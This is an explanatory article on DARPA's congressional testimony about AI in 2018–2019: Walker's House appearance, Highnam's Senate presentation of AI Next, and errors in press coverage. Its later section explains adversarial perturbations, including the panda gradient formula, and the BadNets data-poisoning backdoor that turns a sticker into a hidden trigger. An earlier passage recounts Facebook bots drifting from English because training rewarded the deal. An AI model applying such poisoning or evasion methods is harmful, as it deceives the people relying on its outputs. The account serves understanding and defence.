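# Steven H. Walker and DARPA's testimony to Congress on AI research, 2018–2019

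## Walker, DARPA and the hearings at which the agency spoke

Steven H. Walker is an aerospace engineer who directed the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the part of the US Department of Defense that funds high-risk research, from November 2017 to January 2020. On 14 March 2018, he described the agency's artificial intelligence (AI) work to a House subcommittee in open session. That September, DARPA announced AI Next, a multi-year campaign of more than $2 billion in new and existing AI programmes. Walker's deputy, Peter Highnam, described the agency's AI work to a Senate subcommittee, also in open session, on 12 March 2019, although a Pentagon news story attributed Highnam's testimony to Walker.

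### The agency and its director

The Eisenhower administration created the agency in 1958, and it was still small sixty years later. In *Statement by Dr. Steven Walker*, his written testimony for the House hearing, Walker (2018) put the staff at about 220 government employees. Nearly 100 of them were programme managers, who together oversaw about 250 research programmes. Programme managers come from universities, companies and other government bodies, and stay three to five years on average. They define programmes, set the objectives and track the teams that do the research. Those teams work outside the agency, and DARPA (2017) counted 2,000 contracts, grants and other agreements with public and private "performers". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*, an overview for legislators, treats limited tenure, autonomy and a tolerance for failure as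 elements of a "DARPA model".

A DARPA witness therefore speaks for research that other people carry out and that may well outlast the managers who started it. The agency described AI Next, for example, as a five-year programme, which is as long as most managers stay, and Walker left sixteen months after announcing it.

Walker's background was in aerospace rather than computing. He earned his doctorate in aerospace engineering at the University of Notre Dame and began his career at the Air Force Research Laboratory, working on aircraft exhaust systems. As a DARPA programme manager he started Falcon, a $500 million project with the Air Force on hypersonic flight (more than five times the speed of sound) and cheaper access to space. From 2010 to 2012 he was the Air Force's deputy assistant secretary for science, technology and engineering, and testified to Congress every year as part of the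 job. He became DARPA's deputy director in October 2012 and its acting director when Arati Prabhakar left in January 2017. The Pentagon named him the agency's 21st director on 8 November 2017.

Official sources disagree about when Walker left. DARPA (2020), announcing the appointment of his successor, Victoria Coleman, gave the date as January 2019, which is a year too early. Aitoro (2019), in *DARPA head resigns, moving on to industry*, reported on 17 December 2019 that Walker had announced his resignation that day, effective 10 January 2020, and that Highnam would act as director. Rivers (2020), in *Former DARPA Head Steven Walker to Join Lockheed as VP, CTO*, gave the following Monday as his start date at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. The Science, Technology and Innovation Board's *Steven Walker* (2026), a short member biography, also dates his directorship to 2017–2020, and adds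 that he has since retired from Lockheed Martin and works as a consultant. DARPA's date is probably a typing error, but it would make Highnam the acting director at the time of the March 2019 hearing, when he was still Walker's deputy.

### How a budget hearing works

Each year the president sends Congress a budget request, and committees of both chambers question officials about the parts they oversee. The March 2018 hearing followed the usual course. The House Armed Services Committee's *A Review and Assessment of the Fiscal Year 2019 Budget Request* (2019) is the complete official transcript.

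Each witness submits a prepared statement, which goes into the record in full. Elise Stefanik, who chaired the subcommittee, asked the five witnesses to summarise theirs aloud in five minutes or less. Walker's written statement has a section on AI, but he did not mention the subject in his spoken opening, and it came up only when Stefanik asked him about it.

Members then take turns asking questions, starting with the chair and the senior member of the minority party. Each has five minutes, including the answers. Rick Larsen, a Democrat from Washington State, told one witness to hurry because "I only have 5 minutes". The subcommittee also agreed to let Steve Knight, a colleague from outside it, ask about hypersonic weapons. The session, including a second round of questions, ran from 3.30 to 5.02 in the afternoon, which left little time to follow up on answers.

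A witness who lacks an answer can promise to supply it "for the record", as the Pentagon's Mary Miller did twice when a member asked about contracts for small businesses. Members may also send written questions after the hearing, called questions for the record, and the committee prints the answers with the transcript. These answers can correct spoken ones. At the hearing, Miller agreed when Larsen asked whether science and technology made up about 2.3 per cent of the defence budget, but in her written reply to his later question she gave the figure for the same year as 2.0 per cent.

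The armed services committees authorise defence spending, mainly through the annual National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy, creates or reorganises offices and approves programmes and funding levels. The act for fiscal year 2019, as Stefanik explained later that year in the House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications* (2019), ordered the Secretary of Defense to draw up a strategic plan for AI and established a National Security Commission on the subject. The money comes from appropriations acts, which a different pair of committees writes after its own hearings on the same request. Walker's audience in March 2018 could therefore shape DARPA's instructions and approve its plans, but not fund them. The two processes can overlap. In the summer of 2018, a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics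 (AIP) reported that the Senate's appropriators had approved their defence spending bill on 28 June and that negotiators from the two chambers were still reconciling their versions of the authorisation act.

### The three waves

Walker and Highnam both used DARPA's division of AI's history and hoped-for future into three waves. Walker described it to reporters on 1 March 2018, two weeks before the House hearing, and Roll Call reported his remarks in *DARPA Chief Touts Artificial Intelligence Efforts*.

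In the first wave, people write the rules. Tax software is the standard example: specialists turn the tax code into a long series of "if A, then B" instructions, and the program applies them to each return. In his written testimony in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021), Highnam called such systems "quite successful" but noted that writing rules by hand takes a lot of time and money, which limits where the systems can be used. He told the senators that people would have called this AI forty years earlier but now consider it ordinary computing.

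The second wave is machine learning. To build a system that recognises faces, engineers give it a large set of labelled pictures, and it adjusts its internal settings until it can use the statistical patterns it has picked up to classify new pictures. Walker's examples were facial recognition and the processing of drone video. The work has moved from writing rules to collecting and labelling data. These systems also have a new weakness, which Walker called brittleness, in that they tend to fail, often unexpectedly, when their inputs differ from their training data.

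DARPA used the term "third wave" for AI it hoped to create that could reason in context, adapt when circumstances change and explain its decisions. A third-wave system for drone video would label an object and give the operator the reasons for the label. Walker described the work as "very nascent", but thought it would be important in getting soldiers to trust machines to help them make decisions. The agency's leading example was Explainable AI (XAI), a programme to build accurate machine-learning systems that can explain their decisions to users.

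The first two waves, rules and machine learning, are methods that were both in wide use by 2018. The third is a list of abilities with no particular method attached, and XAI, its showpiece, aimed to achieve one of them with machine learning. The scheme therefore works better as a statement of what DARPA wanted to fund than as a classification of AI systems. Before the House subcommittee, Walker used the terms "second-generation" and "third-generation" AI for the same division.

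### Who testified

Subcommittees of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees held at least five open hearings on defence research or AI between March 2018 and March 2019. DARPA's work came up repeatedly, but the agency had a witness at only two of the hearings.

| Date | Chamber and subject | Witnesses | DARPA's own witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2018 | House: science and technology budget for fiscal 2019 | Steven Walker, Mary Miller, Thomas Russell, Rear Adm. David Hahn, Jeffrey Stanley | Walker |
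| 18 April 2018 | Senate: new technologies and emerging threats | Michael Griffin | None |
| 11 December 2018 | House: AI in the Department of Defense | Lisa Porter, Dana Deasy | None |
| 12 March 2019 | Senate: AI in the Department of Defense | Peter Highnam, Michael Brown, Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan | Highnam |
| 28 March 2019 | House: science and technology budget for fiscal 2020 | Michael Griffin, Bruce Jette, James Geurts, William Roper | None in open session |

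Griffin was the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. He had held the post for about two months when he testified alone at the hearing that the Senate Armed Services Committee published as *Accelerating New Technologies to Meet Emerging Threats* (2020). Porter was his deputy, and Deasy was the department's chief information officer. Brown ran the Defense Innovation Unit, which adapts commercial technology for military use. Shanahan ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the Pentagon had set up in 2018 to bring existing AI into service. Jette, Geurts and Roper were the acquisition chiefs of the Army, Navy and Air Force.

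Three of the five hearings took place after the launch of AI Next, and a different official spoke about the campaign at each. Porter mentioned it in December 2018, Highnam presented it in March 2019, and Griffin mentioned it in one sentence two weeks later. At that last hearing the chairman, James Langevin, announced that DARPA and other bodies would be represented at a classified discussion afterward. The House Armed Services Committee's *Fiscal Year 2020 Budget Request for Department of Defense Science and Technology* (2020) does not identify the agency's representative, so Walker may or may not have attended the discussion.

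He testified behind closed doors on at least one other occasion in these two years. The Congressional Record's *Committee Meetings* (2018) lists him and Griffin as witnesses at a closed hearing of the Senate's defence appropriators on 6 June 2018. *Chairman Richard Shelby Opening Statement* (Shelby, 2018) is the only public record of what the session covered. In it, Shelby named machine learning among the subjects and explained that the senators wanted to discuss Chinese and Russian weapons development in a classified setting. Walker had submitted testimony to the same subcommittee as acting director in May 2017, and had appeared before it as deputy director when it examined the fiscal 2016 budget.

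In these records, Walker testified publicly only once in 2018–2019, at the House hearing of March 2018, before AI Next existed. The records do not cover the House appropriations committee in either year or the Senate appropriations committee in 2019, so he may also have testified publicly there.

### The words credited to Walker in March 2019

The confusion over the Senate hearing comes from the Pentagon's own news service. In *DOD's Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Outlined Before Senate*, Cronk listed the witnesses as Walker, Brown and Shanahan, and quoted "the DARPA director" at some length, including a remark that begins "It's a great time to be at DARPA". The official transcript does not list Walker as a witness, and it attributes that remark and all the others credited to him in the story to Highnam.

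Other sources support the transcript. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2019) for 12 March lists Highnam, deputy director, as the witness from DARPA. The committee posted the agency's prepared statement under his name, as *Statement of Dr. Peter Highnam* (Highnam, 2019). MeriTalk, a trade publication that covered the hearing the same day, also named him. It is unclear how the error arose, but Brown and Shanahan headed their organisations, and Cronk may have assumed that the third witness did too.

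ExecutiveGov, a news site about federal officials, repeated the mistake in its summary of the Pentagon's story, naming Walker as the witness. It also misreported the figures. Highnam had told the senators that about a third of all the agency's programmes were either creating AI technologies or making aggressive use of them. ExecutiveGov applied that fraction to "AI Next projects" instead, which cannot be right, since it would leave two-thirds of an AI campaign neither producing AI nor using it. It also changed Highnam's "over 20 programs running in AI" to 20 new programmes "run by AI".

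Highnam told the hearing that DARPA had "over 80 programs in the agency", which sounds like a total, but ExecutiveGov's summary took it as the number that were "AI-driven". His written statement supports that reading. It counts more than 24 programmes advancing AI and more than 55 others using it, or roughly 80 together. That is about a third of the roughly 250 programmes Walker had reported a year earlier, which matches the share Highnam gave.

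## Walker before the House subcommittee, March 2018

### The money requested

For fiscal 2019 the administration asked Congress for $13.7 billion for defence science and technology, which covers basic research, applied research and the early development of new technology. The lines for those three activities in the Department of Defense's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2018), the official list of research and development requests, add up to $13.70 billion. The same document lists DARPA's request as $3.4388 billion. Excluding management and support costs, DARPA's request was roughly a quarter of the science and technology total.

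Whether the requests were generous depended on the baseline. Stefanik welcomed the $13.7 billion total as an increase of about $500 million over the previous year's request. In a written question after the hearing, Jackie Speier, a Democrat from California, objected that the total was about $350 million below what Congress had enacted for fiscal 2017. DARPA's request was 8.5 per cent above its previous request of $3.17 billion. The Congressional Research Service put the increase at $367 million, or 12 per cent, which implies a baseline of about $3.07 billion, probably the amount Congress had by then provided for 2018.

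Neither Walker nor anyone else at the hearing gave a figure for AI spending. Miller, who represented the Pentagon's research and engineering office, told Stefanik that people from more than 40 defence organisations were meeting weekly about AI, and that they were still trying to understand what the department was spending on it. None of DARPA's lines in the official list has AI in its title.

DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018), which explains the agency's request for information and communications technology, lists amounts for single programmes. DARPA asked for $22 million for Explainable AI in 2019, up from $18.4 million in 2018 and $11.1 million in 2017. The 2019 amount was about 0.6 per cent of the agency's whole request. DARPA asked for $256.7 million for hypersonic missiles, according to the spokesman Roll Call quoted. The comparison is rough because Explainable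 AI was only one of several AI programmes and the hypersonics figure covers a whole field.

### Three paragraphs on Explainable AI

Walker organised his prepared statement around four priorities: defending the homeland, deterring rival powers, stabilisation missions abroad, and foundational research. AI comes under foundational research, after a plan to revive American chip-making and a programme on the safe control of gene editing. It takes up three paragraphs under the heading "Explainable Artificial Intelligence".

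The passage claims a lot for DARPA's early research, crediting it with rule-based expert systems, industrial robots and self-navigating vehicles, among other things. It then lists recent machine learning achievements in translation, image analysis and driverless cars, and concludes: "DARPA's vision, focus, and funding made this possible." The paragraph also credits cheap computing, but it leaves out the companies and universities that did much of the work. Walker was more careful when he spoke, telling the subcommittee that DARPA had "had a hand in much of the development".

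According to the statement, Explainable AI was meant to help people "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the systems they worked with. New systems would explain their decisions, describe their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they would behave in the future.

Users who trust a system "appropriately" rely on it when it is likely to be right and overrule it when it is likely to be wrong, so a good explanation should sometimes lower their confidence. DARPA described the goal differently in its budget exhibit. There, systems had to explain themselves so that developers, users and senior leaders would "feel confident enough to deploy and use" them. A convincing but wrong explanation could produce that confidence while leading users to trust a system when they shouldn't. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes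 evaluations of whether explanations improved users' understanding, trust and task performance. Task performance would best show whether the added trust was deserved. The four-year programme was still in its first year when Walker testified, so he had aims to present but no results.

The budget exhibit is also more specific than the testimony about the method. Researchers would build new kinds of models that people could interpret, along with user interfaces that turned those models into explanations an ordinary user could follow. For 2018 the agency planned three sorts of prototype:

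- deep neural networks, the layered models behind most recent progress, modified to make them easier to interpret;
- models built from the start around explicit structure and causes;
- a separate explainable model of an existing "black box", a system whose inner workings its users cannot follow.

In 2019 the teams were to define common test problems and try to predict which explanations would work.

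Walker's claim about robustness is weaker. He said in his statement that DARPA was advancing the theory of AI "to ensure that systems are robust and efficient" as society came to depend on them, and he put Explainable AI at the centre of this effort. But a system that explains its answers can still fail when conditions change, though the explanation may help an operator catch the failure. Two other programmes in the budget exhibit, neither of which Walker named to the subcommittee, addressed robustness more directly. Assured Autonomy, which grew out of Explainable AI, sought guarantees that vehicles and other machines that learn would stay safe in uncertain surroundings, and DARPA requested $18 million for it. A new $9 million programme, Adversarial AI for RF, would protect military AI, particularly in electronic warfare, from opponents who try to provoke wrong answers.

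### Walker's answer to Stefanik

Stefanik said in her opening remarks that AI particularly interested her and that she would introduce a bill on it the following week. After hearing from Miller about the Pentagon's AI strategy, she asked Walker to discuss DARPA's work and to say, as far as he could in an open session, whether adversaries' use of AI concerned him. His reply is about 300 words long in the House Armed Services Committee's printed version. He said nothing else about AI that afternoon.

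Walker began by saying that DARPA had been involved in AI since 1960, when "our information office director wrote the first paper, Man-Computer Symbiosis". The author was J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who argued that people and computers should work as partners. Walker's account gives the agency too much credit, because Licklider was working for a private engineering firm when he published the paper in 1960 and didn't join the agency until 1962. It also wasn't the first paper on AI, since researchers had been publishing on the subject through the 1950s.

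Walker then turned to machine learning, which he said much of the commercial sector was now applying. "It really should be called machine training", he told Stefanik. The phrase emphasizes such systems' dependence on training data, which makes them brittle. He said DARPA was interested in whether a system could "still give you a good answer" when the environment changes and the data change with it.

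Walker gave two examples of DARPA programmes. The first, Explainable AI, would improve on a machine "just spitting out an answer with a probability of correctness". Explanations would be useful, but they do not address the question he had just asked about adapting. The second, lifelong learning for machines, does address it, since it was meant to let a system respond to new conditions and get back to correct answers.

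Walker's only comment on adversaries was that they, "as well as others", could use AI to manipulate images and videos. DARPA had a programme that used AI to detect such tampering, "to provide some truth-telling in that scenario". It appears in the transcript as "Metaphor", apparently a mishearing of MediFor, short for Media Forensics.

Walker told the legislators about changing data but gave no comparable warning about deliberate attempts to deceive AI systems, which he had discussed with journalists two weeks earlier. On 1 March he told reporters that machine-learning systems could "be tricked easily" and that, from what he had seen so far, "it doesn't take a lot to trick an AI system". He added that DARPA had programmes to make them more robust. These remarks come from a rush transcript that the Defense Writers Group (2018) published with a warning that it may contain errors. An adversary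 fooling American systems is at least as direct an answer to Stefanik's question as an adversary faking a video.

### Langevin and the Facebook chatbots

James Langevin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, spoke next and said he looked forward to cosponsoring Stefanik's bill. He also urged caution, so that AI "doesn't get too far ahead of us that we can't control it". He cited a recent experiment in which, he said, Facebook's AI systems had started talking to each other in an unknown language and "they had to shut it down". He said the government should innovate as much as possible "but also make sure it doesn't get away from ...".

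The story is based on a real experiment. *Deal or No Deal* (2017) describes how Facebook researchers trained software agents to negotiate in ordinary language, using a large collection of negotiations between people. The researchers found that the agents did much better when trained to achieve their goals than when trained only to produce likely human wording. But if training rewards the deal and not proper English, two agents that practise with each other can drift into a shorthand that works for them. The researchers knew of this problem, and listed more varied wording "without diverging from human language" as future work.

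The press raised the alarm weeks later. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017) described how several outlets had called the programs "creepy" and an Australian television channel had declared an "artificial intelligence emergency". Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, gave a more mundane reason for ending the chats, which The Independent repeated: "our interest was having bots who could talk to people". His colleague Dhruv Batra disputed the word "shut". According to Sneha (2017), in *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI After Bots Invent Own*, Batra said the team had reprogrammed the bots to use only English. The two accounts differ on whether anything stopped, but in neither did Facebook lose control of its software or act out of fear.

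Langevin's example was therefore a poor one, but his concern had some basis. The bots had done what their training rewarded, which was not quite what the researchers wanted, and the same mismatch could matter much more in a weapon. Walker was well placed to separate the incident from the general problem, and in his own statement he boasted that DARPA was good at "separating science from science fiction". But before he could do so, Langevin said he would "switch over to another area" and asked all the witnesses about the new National Defense Strategy, and nobody corrected the story.

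No member of the subcommittee raised autonomous weapons with Walker. A reporter at the Defense Writers Group session had asked what he would say to campaigners who wanted to ban or strictly limit them. Walker replied that Pentagon policy was not to put a machine in charge of a decision to use lethal force. He said he agreed with the policy and did not think it stifled innovation, but was not sure that rival powers had the same rule.

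### China: what Walker told Congress and what he told reporters

Stefanik cited China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 as one reason to act. Walker's warning about China concerned semiconductors. In his spoken opening, he said China was "significantly behind the U.S. now" in that field but was investing huge sums of government-directed private capital to acquire the ability to design and manufacture chips. DARPA responded with the Electronics Resurgence Initiative, a programme of research into new materials, circuit-design tools and chip architectures. In his prepared statement, he promised it hundreds of millions of dollars over four years. He did not tell the subcommittee how China and the United States compared in AI, and nobody asked him to.

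He had made that comparison on 1 March. When reporters asked where the United States was falling behind, he named biology and said that "at least right now, we're not falling behind in AI". A reporter then objected that a technology executive, whose name is marked inaudible in the transcript, was travelling the country saying China was far ahead. In its report on the session, Roll Call contrasted Walker's remarks with those of Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon.

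Walker said he did not know exactly what the executive had said. He defended his view by citing DARPA's long involvement in the field, its heavy investment in the next generation of AI, and its use of machine learning in areas such as electronic warfare. He said he would put the country's efforts "up against anybody at this point". He offered no evidence about China's efforts, which he would have needed to show that the United States was not falling behind.

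Schmidt's position was also milder than the coverage suggested. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) presented the date as his own forecast. CNAS, the Washington think tank that hosted him, published the full exchange in a transcript, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017). Schmidt was summarising the Chinese government's published strategy when he said that China would catch up by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. When an audience member asked for his own estimate, he assumed that the American lead would last another five years, after which the two countries would "kind of be at the same level, possibly". He found it hard to see how China could pass the United States in that time.

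The two men therefore disagreed less than the headlines implied. Both thought the United States was holding its own for the moment. Schmidt spoke mainly about how fast China was improving, which Walker did not dispute. Schmidt wanted a national strategy, more money for basic research and easier immigration for talented scientists. Walker told the reporters he did not disagree with people who thought a national approach to AI made sense. They differed more over the Pentagon's standing in AI. CNAS recorded that Schmidt's board had told the military it was not leading in the field. Walker's written testimony described DARPA as "framing and leading" the next wave.

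### The other questions

Marc Veasey, a Democrat from Texas, asked the witnesses which of their adversaries' technologies concerned them. Walker said biology was "the one technology that keeps coming up in my mind" because the field was developing so fast. He cited Safe Genes, the gene-editing programme in his prepared statement, which was looking for ways to reverse an edit or stop it from spreading in the wild. He had given reporters the same answer and added that China was building a large database of its population's DNA. Two other witnesses replied to Veasey, and neither they nor Walker named AI. Admiral Hahn worried about how easily China moved research into military use, and Thomas Russell of the Army mentioned quantum technology.

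Most of the remaining questions to Walker were about weapons and how DARPA worked. Liz Cheney, a Republican from Wyoming, challenged his statement that the United States could "no longer be dominant across all scenarios". He said he wanted to combine existing systems in ways that would surprise an opponent, and she suggested discussing it further in a closed session. She also asked about hypersonic weapons and arms control, and Steve Knight asked whether the hypersonics work was moving fast enough. Walker described Black Jack, a planned constellation of small satellites in low orbit, to Doug Lamborn, a Republican from Colorado. When Rick Larsen asked whether DARPA could still take enough risk, Walker said, "We don't set out to fail, but we do fail along the way".

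Walker added nothing about AI in the questions for the record. The House Armed Services Committee printed one written answer from him, to Jody Hice, a Republican from Georgia, who asked how universities could help with long-term research and training in hypersonics. Walker pointed to research grants from the armed services, DARPA's own basic research, and a flight experiment involving two university-led teams.

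## AI Next before the Senate subcommittee, March 2019

### Walker's announcement

Walker announced AI Next on 7 September 2018, in his closing remarks at DARPA's sixtieth-anniversary symposium in Maryland. In its press release, DARPA (2018) described a multi-year investment of more than $2 billion "in new and existing programs". Walker complained that current machines cannot reason about context, so their training has to cover every eventuality, which he called "not only costly, but ultimately impossible". He wanted machines that could recognise an unfamiliar situation and adapt to it.

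It is hard to tell how much of the money was new. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence*, Walker told the audience that the plan was worth "almost $2 billion" over five years and would comprise all of the agency's AI investments. *US military investing $2 bn in 'next generation' artificial intelligence* (2018), a news story from the same day, reported that the money would pay for about 20 existing projects as well as new ones starting within twelve months. Neither Walker nor Highnam said how much DARPA had been spending before, so the total does not show whether spending increased. Highnam later told the Senate in writing that AI Next was "simply a continuing part" of the agency's historic investment in the field.

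Lisa Porter, the Pentagon's deputy research chief, told a House subcommittee in December 2018 that $2 billion over five years came to roughly $400 million a year, or about 12 per cent of DARPA's 2019 budget request. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan of the JAIC gave a similar figure in a written answer printed by the Senate Armed Services Committee, putting DARPA's share of the fiscal 2020 AI request at $409 million. The JAIC was to get $268 million, and Project Maven, which applies AI to drone video, was to get $250 million. The Pentagon had classified the total for all its AI work.

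Walker ended his speech by crediting Highnam with leading the campaign. Highnam was therefore a natural witness for the Senate hearing, although the Pentagon's news service attributed his words to Walker.

### Five areas and several programme counts

Highnam (2019), in *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, his prepared statement, divided the campaign into five areas:

- **New capabilities:** applying existing AI to military problems and office work. DARPA's announcement had suggested vetting people for security clearances in a week and approving software for use in a day.
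- **Robust AI:** finding out how AI systems fail, which Highnam called "poorly understood", so that the military could rely on them in the field.
- **Adversarial AI:** protecting systems against deceptive inputs, corrupted training data and ordinary hacking.
- **High-performance AI:** getting more computing from less electricity, and cutting the amount of labelled data that training requires. Highnam reported that DARPA had run AI algorithms on analogue hardware 1,000 times faster than on the best digital processors, with a similar gain in power efficiency.
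- **Next-generation AI:** systems that can explain their actions and reason with common sense.

Only the last of these is clearly third-wave research. Much of the campaign was meant to fix or make use of existing machine learning.

The programme counts vary with what DARPA was counting. In September 2018 the agency reported more than 20 programmes that advanced AI and more than 60 that applied it. Highnam reported a similar total, about 80, in March 2019. In his prepared statement, he gave two figures for the programmes applying AI, first more than 55 and later more than 60. The higher figure appears to be carried over from September.

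DARPA's later campaign page, *AI Next*, gives another figure, "some 50 new and existing programs". This is hard to reconcile with Walker's remark that the campaign would comprise all of DARPA's AI investments. Perhaps the agency left out some programmes that merely used AI, such as those on prosthetic limbs, but it did not publish a list that would show whether it had.

### AI Exploration and where the money went

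DARPA usually takes six to nine months to turn a research proposal into a contract. Highnam told the senators about a faster route, AI Exploration, which the agency had announced in July 2018. DARPA posts a topic, researchers have 30 days to respond, and the agency makes awards within the next 60 days. Each award is worth up to $1 million and lasts about 18 months, long enough to test whether an idea is feasible.

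In his written answers, Highnam counted 48 awards totalling $45 million, an average of about $940,000. He also described the 90 days as an average that DARPA had beaten, though in the hearing he had presented it as a limit. The agency worked this quickly by using "other transactions", flexible agreements that avoid many standard procurement rules. According to Porter's testimony in the House Armed Services Committee's transcript, the first round produced 16 awards for work on building physics into machine learning, so that systems would need less data and break less easily.

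The scheme accounted for a little over 2 per cent of AI Next's $2 billion, but it shows how early the third-wave work was. Highnam explained the reason for it at a press session in May 2019: "We don't know what the third wave is going to look like yet" (Defense Writers Group 2019, transcript). DARPA meant to use the small awards to learn where it should start larger programmes.

Highnam also told the senators how DARPA had distributed its AI research money in fiscal 2018. Larger companies received 36 per cent, universities 34 per cent and small businesses 14 per cent. The remaining 16 per cent went to military, energy and other laboratories. In slides from the previous October, Highnam (2018) had put the universities' share of the agency's whole budget at 17 per cent, about half their share of the AI money.

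Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat from New Hampshire, understood the percentages to describe AI development across the country. She asked whether the mix was right and how it compared with the Manhattan Project or the moon landings. Highnam had not made that comparison and promised to take the question back with him. The printed record contains no further answer.

### The panda and the stop sign

Highnam gave the senators two pictures to show how current systems fail. One showed a panda, which a machine-learning system classified correctly until someone laid a faint pattern over the image. People still saw a panda, but the system now classified the image as a gibbon, a small ape, "with high certainty".

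The picture comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their target was GoogLeNet, an image classifier, which labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence and the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent. They calculated the pattern, η, as follows:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y is its correct label, θ is the model's internal settings, and J measures how wrong the model's answer is. The gradient, ∇ₓJ, shows how J would respond to a small change in each pixel value. The sign function keeps only whether each value should go up or down to make the answer worse, and ε sets the size of the change. For the panda, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

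Such tiny changes matter because there are so many of them. A simple linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Shifting each of n inputs by ε in the most damaging direction moves the total by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. If ε is 0.007 and m is 0.1, shifting a thousand inputs moves the total by 0.7, and shifting a hundred thousand moves it by 70. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness.

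The pattern was more deliberate than Highnam's word "noise" suggests. It was computed from the model's own gradients to push every pixel in the direction that increased the model's error, whereas random noise mostly cancels itself out. Training on altered images as well as normal ones provided a partial defence. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit-reading network this way, its error rate on altered images fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, though its average confidence on those it still misread was 81.4 per cent.

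Highnam called the second picture "perhaps of more concern". It showed a stop sign that a trained system mistook for a speed limit sign once a small sticker was added. He first said the sticker was white, then corrected himself to yellow, and he named no source. The best match is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which describes a test where a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it was read as a speed limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

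If that was his source, the error came from the training data. Gu and colleagues acted as a malicious supplier who trains a model for a customer. They added pictures of stop signs with stickers to the training set and labelled them as speed limits, so the network learned to treat the sticker as a secret trigger. Its accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1 per cent, so a customer testing it on clean pictures would probably notice nothing. An honestly trained network would not have learned to associate the note with a speed limit.

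Porter had told the House a similar story three months earlier, about a team at Berkeley that put tape on stop signs. She seems to have meant a different attack, which Gu and colleagues mention in a footnote. In that attack, nobody has tampered with the network, and the attacker designs markings that confuse it, much as with the panda. Training on altered images may help against such markings, but guarding against a hidden trigger requires control over who supplies the data and the model. This mattered for the Pentagon because Shanahan's projects put commercial products first, as he told the same hearing. Gu and colleagues also found that a trigger could survive when a customer retrained the model for a new task. When they adapted a network from American to Swedish signs, its accuracy fell by an average of 25 per cent when the sticker was present.

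### From brittleness to trust

Highnam concluded from the pictures that machines needed common sense and the ability to explain where an inference came from. "Otherwise, trust won't come into place", he said. This argument has the same gap as Walker's case for Explainable AI a year earlier, because an explanation would do little to protect passengers in a car that was already driving past the stop sign. Common sense is in principle a more direct remedy, since a system that understood roads would have other reasons to expect a stop sign at a junction.

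DARPA had started a programme called Machine Common Sense in October 2018. Highnam wrote that the "real breakthrough" in AI would not come until machines could acquire commonsense knowledge, and described two approaches. In one, researchers would build models that learn from experience as infants do, starting with how objects move, how places connect and what other agents intend. They would test the models against milestones from developmental psychology. In the other, a system would read the web to build a store of everyday knowledge and answer questions from a benchmark meant to represent what an average adult knows.

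The Lifelong Learning Machines program, which Walker had mentioned to the House subcommittee, began in 2017. A neural network that learns a new task can lose the ability to do earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. DARPA wanted systems that could keep learning while in use without this loss, and some of its teams were studying how animals and other organisms do this.

In her prepared statement in *Department Of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structures, Investments, And Applications*, Porter (2018) also connected explanation with trust, describing current systems as narrow, brittle and unable to explain themselves, "which makes them hard to trust". But she emphasized measurement more than Highnam did. A commercial image search for cats is tuned for precision, so that every result contains a cat, even if it misses some. Someone looking for missile launchers needs high recall,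 because a false alarm is better than a missed launcher. A system can therefore score well on the wrong test, and explanations of its individual answers would not reveal that.

### The senators' questions

Joni Ernst, the Iowa Republican who chaired the subcommittee, asked how DARPA, the JAIC and the armed services coordinated their research. Highnam answered that DARPA's managers talk to the services before starting a programme, to establish "who cares, who benefits" if it succeeds. He was glad that the JAIC would deploy and maintain the results. Shanahan recalled a count of 511 projects across the department with AI as their main focus in fiscal 2018, and said it was an open question whether they served a common end. He and DARPA were discussing how to hand over finished research, but had not identified any programmes to transfer.

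Ernst also asked about office work, and whether AI could help the Pentagon pass an audit. Shanahan said it could, though the scope would be a challenge. Highnam, whose campaign listed office automation among its aims, was much more cautious in his written answer after the hearing. An auditor has to know accounting rules and how they apply to a particular organisation, which he judged "well beyond current AI capabilities". He said software could help in other ways, such as spotting fraudulent transactions. He advised the department to compare the lifetime cost of any AI product with that of its existing methods.

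Gary Peters of Michigan, the senior Democrat, asked the witnesses about their biggest ethical concerns. Shanahan answered first, citing the laws of war, existing Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, and a set of principles that the Defense Innovation Board was drafting. Peters then asked him and Highnam whether they were working with philosophers and ethicists. "There's always more to do," Highnam replied. He described an ethics panel at a DARPA colloquium the week before, led by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, but he did not name a philosopher. He also raised two technical concerns: bias that people introduce when they choose training data, and the use of systems whose failures nobody fully understands.

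A conference panel is a poor substitute for regular ethical review. DARPA already had a model in its biology office, where a separate panel on ethical and legal questions was standard for every programme, Highnam told reporters in May. The equivalent for AI was "not in place yet".

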